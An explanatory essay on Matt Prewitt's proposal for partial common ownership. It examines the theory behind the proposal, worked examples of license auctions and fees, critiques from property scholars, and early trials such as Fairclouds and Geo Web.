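# Matt Prewitt on partial common ownership and plural property

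## Prewitt's case against permanent private ownership

Partial common ownership (PCO) gives one holder a temporary license to an asset, such as a plot of land or a sculpture, and gives a community a lasting claim to it. Its advocates want it to replace some conventional private property, which owners can keep for as long as they like and sell to anyone. Much of the case for PCO comes from Matt Prewitt, a lawyer and writer who for years led the RadicalxChange Foundation, a nonprofit that experiments with new systems of voting, property and money. The foundation calls PCO and related schemes "plural property" or, on newer pages such as *Plural Ownership*, "plural ownership".

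Prewitt earned an economics degree from Brown University in 2008 and a law degree from the University of Michigan in 2013, and has clerked at the federal district court in southern New York (Sutter Health, *Matthew Prewitt*). He also represented plaintiffs in antitrust and consumer class actions (RadicalxChange, *Matt Prewitt*), and his argument about property is essentially an antitrust lawyer's argument. His current role is unclear. Jess Scully, a former deputy lord mayor of Sydney, had become executive director of the RadicalxChange foundation by the end of September 2025, and an announcement dated October 15 thanked Prewitt as "our former Executive Director" (RadicalxChange, 2025). A newsletter from the same autumn still listed him as president (RadicalxChange, *Welcoming Jess Scully*, 2025). The foundation's 2026 about page omits him from the team list and credits the economist Glen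 Weyl alone with founding it in 2018, but the editor's note to an August 2026 policy brief, *Toward Associational Data Rights* (Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues, 2026), calls Prewitt a co-founder.

### Ownership as a bundle, and the tax behind PCO

Lawyers in the English-speaking world often describe ownership as a bundle of rights. The owner of a house may live in it, keep strangers out, collect rent from it and sell it, and these rights can belong to different people. A tenant has the first two for a while, and the landlord keeps the others. A community land trust divides ownership differently. Places Journal's *Land Power* explains that it separates ownership of the home from ownership of the ground beneath it, to shelter residents from booms and busts in the property market. PCO is another way to divide the rights. Maastricht University's *The Need to Constantly Revisit Our Understanding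 of ‘Ownership’* (2025) contrasts the bundle view with continental civil law, which assumes that ownership is unitary and cannot be divided.

The mechanism behind partial common ownership began as a way to raise revenue. Under a self-assessed tax, often called a Harberger tax, owners declare their property's value, pay tax on it, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. Declaring a lower value reduces the tax but makes a forced sale more likely. The economist Arnold Harberger proposed the tax in 1965, in a paper on tax reform in Latin America. Sun Yat-Sen had suggested a version for land in the early 1900s, with the state as the buyer, and Taiwan ran such a system from 1954 to 1977, according to RadicalxChange's unsigned essay *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026).

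The law professor Eric Posner and Weyl gave the tax a larger purpose. In *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly* (2016), they argued that private property makes every owner a small monopolist, because nobody else can supply that particular house or strip of radio spectrum. Suppose an owner would sell a plot for anything above $100,000 and knows only that the interested buyer values it somewhere between $100,000 and $200,000, with every figure equally likely. The owner maximizes the expected gain by asking $150,000, but half the time the buyer walks away, despite valuing the plot more than the owner does. Economists call this a loss of allocative efficiency, the degree to which assets are held by those who value them most. Posner and Weyl accept that the monopoly also gives owners a reason to improve their assets (investment efficiency), because they can name any price. They designed the tax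 to trade off these two kinds of efficiency.

Prewitt adopts Posner and Weyl's mechanism and much of their vocabulary, but he means something different by monopoly. They are concerned about sales that never happen, whereas he is concerned about power that grows. Power could grow even if every plot went promptly to the highest bidder, so evidence that monopoly prevents sales is not evidence for Prewitt's claim.

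### From the café mug to the idle lot

The argument starts from two features of conventional ownership, which the RadicalxChange foundation's unsigned overview, *Partial Common Ownership*, calls permanence and transferability. Permanence means the owner's power over the asset lasts forever, and transferability means the owner may sell it to the highest bidder. On this view, either feature alone is fairly harmless. A permanent right that cannot be sold stays with the people it belongs to, and a right that can be sold but soon expires gives nobody lasting control. Together, the two features allow control of an asset to leave permanently the place that makes it valuable.

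In *PCO*, Prewitt and his colleague Jack Henderson (2024) discuss why the place should have any claim at all. Their example is a mug on a café table. To the customer it is a mug. Seen more closely it is clay, and seen from farther away it is one piece of the café's tableware, and then a tiny part of a city. They call these the "layers" of an object, and they think ownership should reach no more layers than the owner's use requires. The café already works this way. The customer has the mug for a few minutes, the shopkeeper has it until it breaks, and neither has more control than they need to drink a coffee or run a shop.

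Their contrasting case is a city lot, whose buyer can leave it empty for decades, call the police on anyone who walks in, and then sell at a profit. The owner did no work to earn that profit. The lot's price rose because other people built the streets, opened the shops and made the district somewhere worth living. Prewitt had made the same point in *How To Harness Cities' Hidden Public Wealth*, an earlier article with Joel Rogers, a professor of law and sociology. Prewitt and Rogers observe that a half-acre of bare ground costs more in a city center than in open country because there are people around it and infrastructure that brings them together. They credit the complaint to Henry George, whose *Progress and Poverty* (1879) proposed a tax on the value of land without its buildings.

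Prewitt and Henderson extend the argument beyond land by distinguishing two kinds of capital. Artificial capital exists because someone's labor made it, and they grant that owning it can reward that labor. Natural capital has value that no one's labor created and that arises from the way many people use it and act around it. They consider most valuable assets, including companies and ideas, a mixture of the two. The distinction matters more to the argument than the mug example does, because it limits what the argument applies to and leaves a carpenter's claim to a table nearly intact. It also requires someone to decide how much of a given asset is natural, which they propose to do by estimating how often the asset would change hands at auction.

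If everyone expects a district to prosper, the price of a lot there already includes the expected growth, and a buyer today pays the seller for it. The unearned gain may therefore have gone to somebody two or three sales back, and taking it from the present owner would mean charging a person who had already paid for it in full. Prewitt's practical proposals avoid this injustice. He and Rogers want cities to begin with land they already own and to buy more over time, and he doubts that the United States could convert existing titles through a tax without triggering the Takings Clause, the constitutional rule that government must pay for property it takes. But a city that buys at the market price also pays for the growth that everyone expects, so past windfalls stay with the people who received them, and the community shares only in growth that the price does not yet reflect.

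Prewitt's last step is to claim that such power compounds. In RadicalxChange's interview *Matt Prewitt*, a 2024 podcast conversation with the political scientist Margaret Levi, he said that owning "certain kinds of things" gives a power that can reinforce itself and grow exponentially. He offered no figures and did not explain the mechanism, though one possibility is that rising rents pay for the next purchase, which brings in more rent. Levi added another, pointing out that advantage often accumulates through inheritance. Still, a plot of land in a shrinking town gives its owner no growing power over anyone, and a landlord with many rivals may not have much either. The claim therefore depends on which kinds of things Prewitt means, and he leaves that open. This step has the least support of any in his argument, and the political part of his case depends on it.

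### A repair of liberalism

Prewitt told Levi that he takes the critics of liberalism seriously but finds many of their alternatives "underbaked or utopian or dangerous". By liberalism he means a theory about constraining power. He borrows its core from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, though he does not fully accept either of Dworkin's two principles. The first is that coercive power is illegitimate unless it shows equal concern for everyone subject to it. The second is that it must respect each person's right and responsibility to decide what a good life is.

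Property seems neutral because the same rules of title apply to everybody and favor no particular idea of how to live. Prewitt thinks liberal societies have relied on property and money for this reason, but that the neutrality is only formal. He argues that these institutions do not express equal respect, and that the concentrations of wealth that form through them become "nodes of illiberal power" inside societies that call themselves liberal.

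Levi questioned Prewitt's definition of "legitimate" power as power that is justified "in the context of a legal ordering". Property and money are already within the law, she replied, so by that definition they are already legitimate. Prewitt answered that he meant something deeper than legality, since lawful power can still have something morally wrong with its ordering. Levi accepted this but noted that he had put it differently a moment before. If legality doesn't settle whether power is acceptable, Prewitt needs another test, and he proposes compounding.

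Prewitt argues that some private ownership is the same type of power as a government's. A government stops everyone else from using force, so its own power tends to entrench itself, which makes it "a classic example of a monopoly". Prewitt does not object to that monopoly, because he wants less coercion in society overall, but he concludes that power of this type is dangerous enough to need liberal constraints. He thinks liberals mistakenly impose principles meant for governments on associations that pose no such danger, which disrupts those associations and breeds resentment, while leaving large owners alone.

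If compounding power is acceptable when properly constrained, as in Prewitt's comparison with the state, then his argument supports constraining ownership but not abolishing it. He seems content with that. In a companion episode, RadicalxChange's *Margaret Levi* (2024), he called formal title a "double edged sword" because it protects people from interference but also lets some of them exert more dominion than they should. PCO is his attempt to keep the protection for a fixed period while removing the permanent dominion.

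### Why not shares, or the state?

Prewitt thinks two older remedies for concentrated ownership fall short. If a hundred people each own a hundredth of a sculpture, he told Levi, they have turned it into a financial asset but still have to decide whose living room it goes in. Prewitt and Henderson add that dividing ownership spreads the same "extractive incentives" among more people. The foundation's 2026 essay cites Russia as a warning. When the country gave its citizens shares in state enterprises in the 1990s, well-placed buyers acquired them cheaply within weeks, and an oligarchy followed. The example closely fits the argument about permanence and transferability, because the shares conferred lasting control and anyone could sell them.

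The complaint about management is weaker. RadicalxChange argues that fractional ownership does not specify who should run the asset. This is true of the sculpture but not of an ordinary company, where shareholders elect a board and the board appoints managers. Companies have other faults, some of which Prewitt and Henderson describe.

State ownership settles who is in charge, but Prewitt worries that a dysfunctional or unrepresentative government will hold the asset in the public's name without serving the public. He makes an exception for shared arrangements that already work. When Levi asked whether PCO should replace commons of the kind that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied, Prewitt said no and gave parks as an example of something nobody needs to fix. His worry about representation also applies to PCO, where some body must hold the community's permanent claim. Participants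 in the salon behind the 2026 essay raised this problem, saying that collective bodies that hold a public stake become less trustworthy as they grow.

### Owners already face limits

A skeptic can reply that no owner has unlimited rights. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in 1765 of the owner's "sole and despotic dominion", but Schmidtz (2018), in *Property*, points out that easements, covenants, nuisance law and zoning have always limited it. Posner and Weyl describe a "mixed regime" in which squatters can gain title to unused land and governments can force sales. Property taxes return some of a lot's value to the city every year, and patents expire. If the law already protects other people's interests in property, partial common ownership may be an elaborate substitute for better taxes and zoning.

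Prewitt and Henderson accept the description but deny that the limits work. They write that property taxes are often far too high or far too low, zoning often impedes the public interest, and patent law applies a single term to every invention. They attribute these failures to an impossible workload, because the state must understand every class of asset in every setting while the world keeps changing. "We need to take pity on the state," they conclude, and find other legitimate bodies to share the work. They give no figures for how inaccurate the taxes are or how much harm zoning does. Posner and Weyl give a more specific reason for doubt, which is that the existing exceptions rely on imperfect valuations of property by officials and judges.

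George's land tax is the hardest case for Prewitt. He and Rogers themselves say that it is among the most efficient taxes, could rise as high as the value of the bare land, and worked in early twentieth-century German cities and for decades in parts of Pennsylvania. A city that levied it in full would collect the value the neighborhood creates and leave the owner in permanent possession. The idle lot would then be a case for taxing land, with no need for temporary licenses. Prewitt and Rogers respond that auctions would reveal land values more accurately than assessors do and would shield the figures from political pressure. That is a reasonable claim about administration, but it is much narrower than the claim that permanent ownership is itself the problem. Under their plan, the market would set the price of each license, but the government would still have to weigh public revenue against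 long-term investment whenever it chose the rate of the fee.

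## How the license, the auction and the fee work

Suppose a city owns a storefront and wants a business in it without giving up the building. Under PCO it auctions a two-year license, and Ana, a baker, wins with a bid of $100,000. As steward she can run the shop and keep others out much as an owner would. After two years the license must go back to auction, where Ben outbids Ana at $120,000. His money goes to Ana, minus a fee for the community, which holds the residual. If the fee is 5% of the winning bid, the community gets $6,000 and Ana gets $114,000. She profits from the rise in price, and she would have borne the loss if the best bid had been $80,000.

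If Ana outbids Ben instead, she owes the price to herself, so only the fee changes hands, as Prewitt explained to Levi in the RadicalxChange interview. Levi asked how this differs from the 99-year leases on British homes. The difference is the payment to the outgoing steward. A tenant whose lease runs out has nothing to sell, whereas Ana can profit from improvements her successor pays for. Prewitt and Henderson therefore call the license a form of equity.

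### What Prewitt changed

In Posner and Weyl's version, a buyer can force a sale at any moment. Prewitt told Levi that a constant auction illustrates the theory well but is impractical, because people often need to know they can keep an asset for a while before they can do anything useful with it. A fixed term gives Ana two years in which nobody can buy her out, but someone with a better use for the shop may have to wait that long for it.

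Prewitt also changed how assets enter the system. Posner and Weyl would bring in existing property through a tax, which he suspects would trigger the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause. The clause requires "just compensation" when government takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court has interpreted that phrase as fair market value, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Governments routinely tax property without compensating owners, but this tax would come with forced sales, and Posner and Weyl themselves write that people would be "more like lessees" than owners. An owner could plausibly argue that the government had taken the difference between owning and leasing. If the city already owns the building, or buys it from a willing seller, no owner loses title without consent.

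### Does the fee make prices honest?

Prewitt and Henderson claim that if the fee equals the turnover rate, the steward has no reason to bid too high or too low. The idea comes from the self-assessed tax, so it is easiest to follow with a declared price. A steward who values the asset at v declares a price p. With probability q(p) a buyer accepts and pays p. Otherwise the steward keeps an asset worth v. Either way she pays a fee at rate t on the price she declared, so her expected payoff is

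q(p)p + (1 − q(p))v − tp.

If she raises the price by a dollar, she collects a dollar more whenever a sale happens, which is worth q(p) on average, and she pays t more in fees. She also loses some sales, each of which would have earned her p − v. At p = v she loses nothing by missing those sales, because the asset and the money are worth the same to her. That leaves only the extra revenue and the extra fee, which cancel when t = q(v).

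Suppose the steward's value, v, is $60 and the rival's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. The steward's best price in dollars is then 80 − 50t, where t is the fee rate. With no fee, she asks $80, and the $20 above her true value is the monopoly markup that worries Posner and Weyl. With a 40% fee, which equals the chance that the rival values the asset above $60, she declares her true value. With a 60% fee, she declares $50 and may lose the asset to someone who values it less than she does.

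Weyl and the economist Anthony Lee Zhang proved a general version of this result in *Ownership of the Means of Production* (2016). They describe the owner as selling a share q of the asset to buyers while buying a share t from the government at the same price. She wants a high price if she sells more than she buys, and a low one if she buys more than she sells. If the shares are equal, she has no reason to distort the price.

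However, the fee rate at which a steward would price honestly differs from one steward to the next. With a 40% fee, a steward who values the asset at $80 would declare $70, and one who values it at $40 would declare $50. Weyl and Zhang acknowledge that no single rate makes everybody honest, though in their simulations a rate equal to the average probability of sale came close. The fee also has to match how often the asset changes hands. RadicalxChange gives a 5% fee as an example and suggests licenses of 6 to 24 months. If the 5% is charged yearly, it suits an asset that gets a new steward about once in twenty years. Stewards of an asset that changed hands more often would still overprice it.

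PCO's auction creates a bigger problem because when Ana loses, she receives Ben's bid, not her own. If rivals bid exactly what the asset is worth to them, a winning steward pays the fee on her own bid, and a losing steward receives the rival's bid less the fee, then Ana's best bid in the same example is 60/(1 + t), or about $43 with a 40% fee. She has no reason to inflate her bid, since it no longer affects what she receives in a sale, but a higher bid still raises her fee if she stays. She therefore bids low and could lose the shop to somebody who values it at $50. Under these rules, she bids what the shop is worth to her only if the fee is zero.

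Weyl and Zhang later designed their own auction version, the "depreciating license" (*Depreciating Licenses*, 2021). The license never expires, but the public administrator reclaims a share t of it at each auction. The highest bidder wins, and the second-highest bid sets the price. A steward who wins pays t times that price to keep the asset, and one who loses receives the price minus the administrator's share. Because a losing steward's own bid may set the price, she again has a reason to bid high. With a 40% fee she bids $75, and her bid falls to $60 only when the fee reaches 100%, at which point the license is a plain short-term rental.

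The best bids for a steward who values the asset at $60, to the nearest dollar, are:

| Rule | No fee | 40% fee | 60% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steward declares a price | $80 | $60 | $50 |
| Losing steward receives the rival's bid, less the fee | $60 | $43 | $38 |
| Weyl and Zhang's depreciating license | $80 | $75 | $71 |

Prewitt and Henderson's claim is correct for a declared price but not for either auction. They say the winning bid goes to the last steward but don't specify the auction's other rules, on which the incentives depend. The depreciating license is safer in one respect, because its fee can never push bids below the steward's true value, whereas a self-assessed tax set too high can.

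### Thin markets and the record in Taiwan

This assumes that somebody might buy. If no rival appears, q is zero, and the steward does best by declaring the lowest value the rules permit.

Taiwan's land tax came close to that case. Only the government could buy land at the owner's declared price, and in the first decade it bought none, because of what Taiwan Today's *Urban Land Reform* (1964) called "technical difficulties". A 1964 amendment let the government buy land at the declared value, or tax it at the official value, if the owner's declaration was about 20% below the official assessment. That summer, about 64% of declared values were 80% of the assessment, another 35% matched it exactly, and fewer than 1% were higher. Nearly every owner had based the declaration on the official valuation, which self-assessment is supposed to replace.

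The Taiwanese legal scholar Yun-chien Chang studied whether self-assessed land values in Taiwan would give accurate compensation when the state takes land. *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation* (Chang 2012) found that most landowners rationally declared low values. Chang later described the result of this and an earlier study as "systematic under-compensation". This is what the formula predicts when a forced sale is unlikely. Taiwan is therefore good evidence that a fee alone doesn't produce honest prices, but it doesn't show what would happen if private buyers could force a sale.

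A PCO auction with one serious bidder would resemble the Taiwanese case, and Prewitt and Henderson's long-term plan to restrict some auctions to members of a community makes a single serious bidder more likely. Weyl and Zhang also warn that if the same few bidders meet repeatedly, they may develop strategies, including threats, that the model doesn't cover. The auction would work best with a great many bidders, but the fee would then have little to correct. Even permanent owners in such a market nearly always sell to someone who values the asset more, so the best fee falls toward zero.

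### What a license costs

Prewitt and Henderson expect licenses to sell for "only a fraction" of the price of conventional ownership. The arithmetic is simple if income and prices hold steady. A buyer earns a yearly income, pays a yearly fee on the license's price, and gives up the return that the money could have earned elsewhere. These balance when

price = yearly income / (discount rate + yearly fee).

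At a discount rate of 5%, an asset that earns $5,000 a year is worth $100,000 outright. With a 5% fee, its license is worth $50,000. The residual, which yields $2,500 a year in fees, is worth the other $50,000. Prewitt and Henderson expect the residual to hold most of the financial value, which would happen only if the fee exceeded the discount rate. With a 2.5% fee, the license would be worth about $67,000 and the residual about $33,000.

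The lower price helps a baker who can't borrow $100,000, though she pays for the rest of the asset through the fee. If the city buys the building for $100,000 and sells the license for $50,000, it has to wait years for the other $50,000. RadicalxChange proposes philanthropic loans to cover the gap and expects better use of the asset to more than repay the city over time. In Weyl and Zhang's model, however, the administrator's total revenue, counting the first sale and all later fees, is highest when licenses are permanent and carry no fee. A fee reduces revenue by weakening investment and lowering the prices that stewards hold out for. The loss is very small at low fees, and Weyl and Zhang note that it could become a gain if the first auction drew few bidders.

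### How large are the gains?

The fee also discourages improvements. If Ana adds a dollar of lasting value that any successor would pay for, she keeps only 1 − t of it. With a 40% fee, she stops investing once a dollar of added value costs her more than 60 cents. In the 2016 model, the best fee is therefore below the rate that would lead holders to ask exactly what the asset is worth to them. It is still above zero, because a small fee discourages only improvements that were barely worth making, while allowing the most valuable of the sales that high asking prices had blocked.

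Weyl and Zhang then built a larger model, in which new buyers keep arriving and owners' values change over time, and fitted it loosely to existing markets for durable assets. The best fee in the model was about 2.5% a year, half the rate at which such assets now change hands, and it raised the value the assets produced by about 4%. If the fee applied to all capital in the economy, the gain would be roughly 1% of GDP a year. Weyl and Zhang recommend half the observed turnover rate as a rule of thumb, whereas Prewitt and Henderson recommend the full rate. The full rate brings asking prices closer to owners' true valuations but reduces investment more than the half rate does. In the published version of their article, *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (2017), Posner and Weyl suggested a fee of 5% to 10% a year for most assets.

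These gains come from a model, not from a real market. Katrina Wyman, a law professor at New York University, makes this her main economic complaint in *In Defense of the Fee Simple* (2017). The fee simple is the permanent form of ownership that covers more than 99% of private land in the United States. Wyman argues that the case against it depends on three things its critics haven't shown: that land is badly misallocated, that permanent ownership is the cause, and that reform would do more good than harm. Zoning could also explain why land in expensive cities stays in poor uses. The best evidence of holdouts that she discusses is a study of 2.3 million parcels in Los Angeles County, which found that land buyers later combined into larger sites sold for 15% to 40% more than other land. Wyman replies that such plots may be worth more together.

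Wyman's demand for evidence applies less to Prewitt than to Posner and Weyl. She notes that a proposal to add a new form of ownership may need less proof than a proposal to overhaul the existing ones, and a city that licenses a few storefronts is only adding one. But her doubts about who sets the rate apply fully to PCO. She points out that Posner and Weyl assume the rate is set by something like a perfectly informed algorithm, immune to politics. Prewitt and Henderson suggest that AI could predict turnover rates, which might help with the information problem but not the political one.

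### Investment and secure possession

The fee reduces the return on slow investments most. If an improvement raises the asset's price long before it pays off, the steward pays a higher fee at every auction in between. By Weyl and Zhang's formula, an improvement that pays off ten auctions later returns only 57 cents on the dollar to the person who made it if the fee is 5% at each auction. RadicalxChange proposes modest fees and adjustable license lengths. Weyl and Zhang suggest charging less in the early years, or writing investment duties into the license, as American oil leases and spectrum licenses often do. But they add that officials seldom know enough to choose the right investments.

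The payment to the outgoing steward doesn't compensate her for investments that only she can use. Ben won't pay for an oven that Ana built around her own recipes. A short license also gives Ana less time to recoup what she spent. In *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses*, Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang agreed with telecom companies that three years is too short to recoup some investments in wireless networks. RadicalxChange suggests an even shorter term for PCO licenses, 6 to 24 months, although its stewards would receive the next bid, unlike a company whose license lapses.

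Prewitt's fixed terms answer the complaint that owners could lose an asset without warning. *Self-Funding Harberger Taxes*, an essay on copyright, asks who would sign a long and costly contract with J. R. R. Tolkien's heirs if someone else could buy the rights without notice. Under PCO, whoever signed would at least know when the heirs' license ends. But a film that takes eight years to make would still need a license of at least eight years, and each year added to the license is another year in which nobody with a better use for the asset can bid for it.

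### Homes and neighboring plots

Lee Anne Fennell, a law professor at the University of Chicago, criticizes the fee simple, but in *Property Attachments* (2019) she also criticized Posner and Weyl's plan to put everyone's belongings permanently up for sale. Suppose a family values its house at $300,000 and nobody else would pay more than $200,000. To be certain of keeping the house, the family must declare more than $200,000. If it declares its true value at a 5% rate, it pays $5,000 a year more than it would on a $200,000 declaration, because it is attached to the place. Wyman objects on grounds of freedom. A permanent owner can refuse to sell for any reason or none, which protects her from "the whims of others".

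Prewitt avoids much of this by not applying PCO to existing homes. Someone who buys a PCO license knows from the start that it will go back to auction. But if a land trust put housing plots under PCO, the residents would become as attached to their homes as anyone else. The auction rules could help, because under the depreciating license a steward who stays pays the fee on the runner-up's bid. The family would pay on $200,000 however much it loved the house, but it could still lose the house to a richer bidder.

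Plots that depend on each other are harder to handle. Weyl and Zhang model a single asset, and they acknowledge that land and spectrum often involve several assets that are worth more together. If Ana's bakery occupies two adjoining units and she loses one, the other may be useless to her. Prewitt's fixed terms also bring back some of the difficulty of assembling land that Posner and Weyl wanted to remove. Under their tax, a developer could buy ten neighboring lots at their declared prices in a single day. Under PCO, the developer might have to win ten auctions over several years, while rivals who had noticed the plan bid up the last few lots. A city could make all the licenses on a block expire together, but then ten businesses would face losing their premises at once.

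### Weyl's second thoughts

Weyl came to think that the original design had a deeper flaw. In RadicalxChange's *Why I Am not a Market Radical*, he criticizes *Radical Markets*, the book in which he and Posner popularized the tax, for treating people as isolated individuals. His example is an art auction with four bidders. Two are colleagues who share an office in New York, the third is a public gallery they both donate to, and the fourth is a developing country that wants the work returned. Each colleague would be nearly as happy if the other won, and both would be glad to see the gallery get it cheaply. The country has no such ties to the other bidders. Standard auction theory assumes that bidders care only about what they get and what they pay, but some of these bidders also care who else wins, so the highest bid doesn't reliably identify which bidder should have the work.

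This weakens the efficiency results above, including Weyl's own, wherever bidders know one another, as they usually will in PCO's neighborhoods and artists' collectives. He also faults the book for imagining that "some sort of global super state" would hand the revenue back to individuals, when communities had created much of the value. Prewitt's residual corrects this by giving a particular community the fee and a share in governing the asset. But well-connected bidders keep their advantage in the auction unless the community writes rules against it.

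## The community's share and the objections from property theory

### Who holds the residual

Whoever holds the residual writes the rules for the auction. For a plot of land, Prewitt and Henderson suggest that the people who live nearby hold it, because they lose the most when an owner shuts them out and their activity contributes the most to the land's value. The group changes as people move in and out, and it might also include people who work there, the city, or someone who represents the local ecosystem. The holders would decide what the steward may do with the plot, who may bid for it, and what percentage of the winning bid goes to the community. In a company, license holders would hire and fire the managers, as shareholders do now, while residual holders would control the charter and bylaws.

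Prewitt and Henderson forbid the sale of the residual because they regard it as a political right, more like a vote than a share in a company. If residents could sell, one buyer could acquire the residuals of a whole district and bring back permanent ownership. But the ban has drawbacks. A neighborhood that needs a new school roof can't pay for it by selling its future fees, and a lender is unlikely to accept those fees as security because it could never seize them. A family that leaves after thirty years also gives up its share, even though the family that replaces it gets one immediately.

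Existing members also gain by keeping others out. If a hundred households split the $6,000 fee from Ana's storefront, each gets $60. A new apartment block with another hundred households would cut that to $30, unless the newcomers' spending raised the next winning bid. The motive to exclude people is weaker if the money goes to a common purpose. In the interview with Levi, published by RadicalxChange, Prewitt preferred to give residuals to institutions such as trusts, which could spend the income on a particular mission. He would leave parks and other working commons alone, so they would need no residual.

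### Insurance for artists

Prewitt's main example of a residual holder is a collective of young artists who don't yet know which of them will succeed. They sell licenses to their works instead of the works, and the collective holds all the residuals. Suppose ten artists each license one work, and years later nine of the licenses sell for $1,000 each and the tenth for $91,000. At a 5% fee, the collective receives $5,000, or $500 per artist. Without pooling, nine artists would have received $50 each and the tenth $4,550. Prewitt compares the arrangement to social insurance.

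He expects the "lion's share" of any great success to go to the artists, but that depends on the fee. If the outgoing collector paid $1,000 for the license to the famous work, she leaves with $86,450, while the collective gets $4,550 from that sale. With yearly auctions, a steady price and a 5% discount rate, the future fees are worth about as much as the collector's gain, so each side gets about half. Even so, the artists do better than they would with resale royalties, which RadicalxChange's *Partial Common Ownership of Art* describes as hard to enforce, especially internationally. Royalties are also due only on a sale, whereas a PCO steward who keeps a work for decades still pays at every auction.

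The insurance works only if artists join before they know how successful they will be and can't easily leave afterwards. A sculptor who became famous could sell her next piece outright, and the collective would keep only the fees from works she had already licensed. To prevent this, the collective would have to claim its members' future work from the start, which is a lot to ask of a young artist.

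Levi asked whether an artist's children would inherit a share of the fees. Prewitt said that a collective could do it "either way", but he leaned toward having the collective hold the residual, so that no individual has a share to leave to an heir. That prevents inherited advantage only if membership isn't hereditary, because a collective that admitted its members' children first would still pass the income down through families.

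### When the richest bidder wins

Prewitt and Henderson say that auctions held in money raise the "most principled and compelling worries" about PCO. They compare money with language and physical force. Speaking Turkish influences only people who understand it, money influences nearly every adult, and force works even on animals and objects. The more general a form of influence is, the less its user has to understand the people it affects. An investment fund could outbid a bakery without knowing anything about the street, so an auction in dollars brings back some of the indifference to local life that Prewitt and Henderson dislike in ordinary ownership.

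It also favors people with more money. On a RadicalxChange podcast panel, Kevin Seagraves, who runs a crypto lending company, recalled an example from *Radical Markets* in which poor people in Rio de Janeiro occupy hillsides with some of the best views, and a self-assessed tax would let richer people buy them out. "That actually sounds like a bad thing to me," Prewitt replied. He conceded that valuable assets would often go to wealthier people under PCO, but argued that the wealthy would also lose assets they had left idle, and that the fees would go mainly to people who aren't wealthy.

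The point about fees fails in Rio if the residual belongs to whoever lives nearby. The outbid families would receive one payment, move away and lose their share of the residual, and the later fees would go to the richer people who replaced them.

Prewitt and Henderson's longer-term answer is to restrict auctions to community members and hold them in a currency that circulates only within the community. Henderson told the journalist Ashley Hopkinson (2024), in *Conversation with Jack Henderson*, that universal currencies let people extract value from a community and move it elsewhere. According to RadicalxChange, identity checks would help ensure that licenses rotate among real members.

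Suppose a community gave every member 1,000 tokens a year to spend on licenses. A millionaire would have the same budget as a cleaner, and a bid would show how much a member wanted the storefront compared with the workshop or the garden plot. Some universities use a similar system for popular courses, giving students points to bid for places. But the equality depends on rules that Prewitt and Henderson don't specify. If members can buy tokens with dollars, the rich regain their advantage. If outgoing stewards can save the tokens they receive, early winners will be able to outbid everyone else later. Ana also couldn't use the tokens she received to pay her flour supplier.

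Someone also has to decide who is a member. Prewitt and Henderson suggest a judicial test, an administrator, a democratic process or some combination, with AI to assist. A vote can't choose the first members, because someone has to decide who votes first. Once the group exists, its members benefit from keeping it small, since they share the fees among fewer people and face fewer rival bidders. People who would like to move to the neighborhood have no say. Prewitt and Henderson want eligibility to respect anti-discrimination rules, but a requirement of ten years' residence would exclude every recent immigrant without mentioning immigration.

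Closing the auction to outsiders also costs money. Suppose Ben, who would pay $120,000 for Ana's license, lives outside the community, and the highest local bid is $80,000. A members-only auction reduces the community's fee from $6,000 to $4,000 and the amount Ana receives from $114,000 to $76,000. The community might reasonably give up $2,000 to have a local shopkeeper, but Ana loses $38,000. Later stewards would bid less to account for the restriction, so whoever holds the license when the rule changes loses the most.

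### What the trials have tested

One trial, Fairclouds, has already used something like a community currency. It is a collection of cloud drawings that raises money for Indigenous communities around Salinas Grandes, in northern Argentina, who oppose lithium mining on their ancestral land. More than 5,000 people have contributed drawings, according to the studio of Tomás Saraceno, the Argentine artist behind the project. Saraceno and the Aerocene Foundation, an environmental nonprofit, developed it with RadicalxChange and the arts technology team at Serpentine, a London gallery. Fairclouds' *Who is involved?* lists Prewitt as one of three project leads. He and two colleagues had already made the case for PCO in art in *Rethinking Art Ownership*, arguing that conventional ownership alienates artists from the collaborators, neighborhoods and collectors who should be their allies (Berman, Ivanova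 and Prewitt 2023).

The original plan, in Studio Tomás Saraceno's *Cloud Imagination*, was to auction the work to a temporary steward for a set number of years. RadicalxChange's *Federated Data Bargaining with OpenMined* (2025) announced a beta test of a version without an auction. The partners set the price of each one-year license, and several people can hold licenses to the same cloud (Fairclouds' *Glossary*). According to Fairclouds' *What is a Cloudsteward Licence?*, 90% of the price supports the communities and 10% pays for upkeep. Stewards can renew for half the new price. If they leave and somebody else buys the license, they receive half its value in credits, which have no monetary value and can be used only for further Fairclouds licenses.

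Fairclouds tests the community's residual share more than it tests the license. The Salinas Grandes communities receive income and can set guidelines for how stewards display the drawings. But licenses are not auctioned to find out who values them most, and one person can usually hold a license without displacing another. The "Community" that sets prices also includes Saraceno's studio, Aerocene, Serpentine and RadicalxChange, so the people whose land is at stake share control with the project's designers.

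In *Partial Common Ownership for Serpentine Arts Technologies*, RadicalxChange lists a prototype, a pilot and a network of interested artists and institutions as results, but gives no figures for sales or for money passed on to the communities. The project was still seeking stewards in 2026, when material for a Saraceno exhibition at Haus der Kunst in Munich included an invitation to join.

The same partnership built pco.art, which is much closer to Prewitt's design. An artist chooses the length of the license, the fee and who may be a steward, and names a "Creator Circle" to receive the fee, which might include studio assistants or a community that inspired the work. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can hold the auctions and distribute the money. RadicalxChange refers to "early usage" of pco.art in digital art markets, but Fairclouds' *What is partial common ownership?*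 describes the system as running on a test network, where tokens have no real value. If that is still true, it has handled no real money. PCOArt calls the system experimental, and a 2024 security audit covered only part of it.

Geo Web, a separate project, has used real money. It sells the right to place augmented-reality content at a physical location, such as a virtual sculpture that people in a park can see through their phones. Its rules resemble Posner and Weyl's tax more than Prewitt's timed auctions. Holders declare a price and pay 10% of it a year, but they have seven days to respond to a bid and can refuse it by paying a penalty of 10% of the bid (Geo Web).

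A profile on the voting site of Optimism, the blockchain network that Geo Web uses, reports 310 land claims and $150,000 in crowdfunding and matching grants (Optimism's *Geo Web*). The land market has raised far less. In July 2023 the project distributed 4 ether, a cryptocurrency, to software projects. Two ether, then worth under $4,000, came from the land market and the other two from grants, according to Geo Web's *Network Funds Allocation* (2024). Small donors' contributions determined how the money was divided among the projects, and about 61% went to Geo Web's own contributors and security program. The project ran a second round in early 2024 and updated its statement of principles that May (Geo Web (2024)), but it is unclear how active the land market is now.

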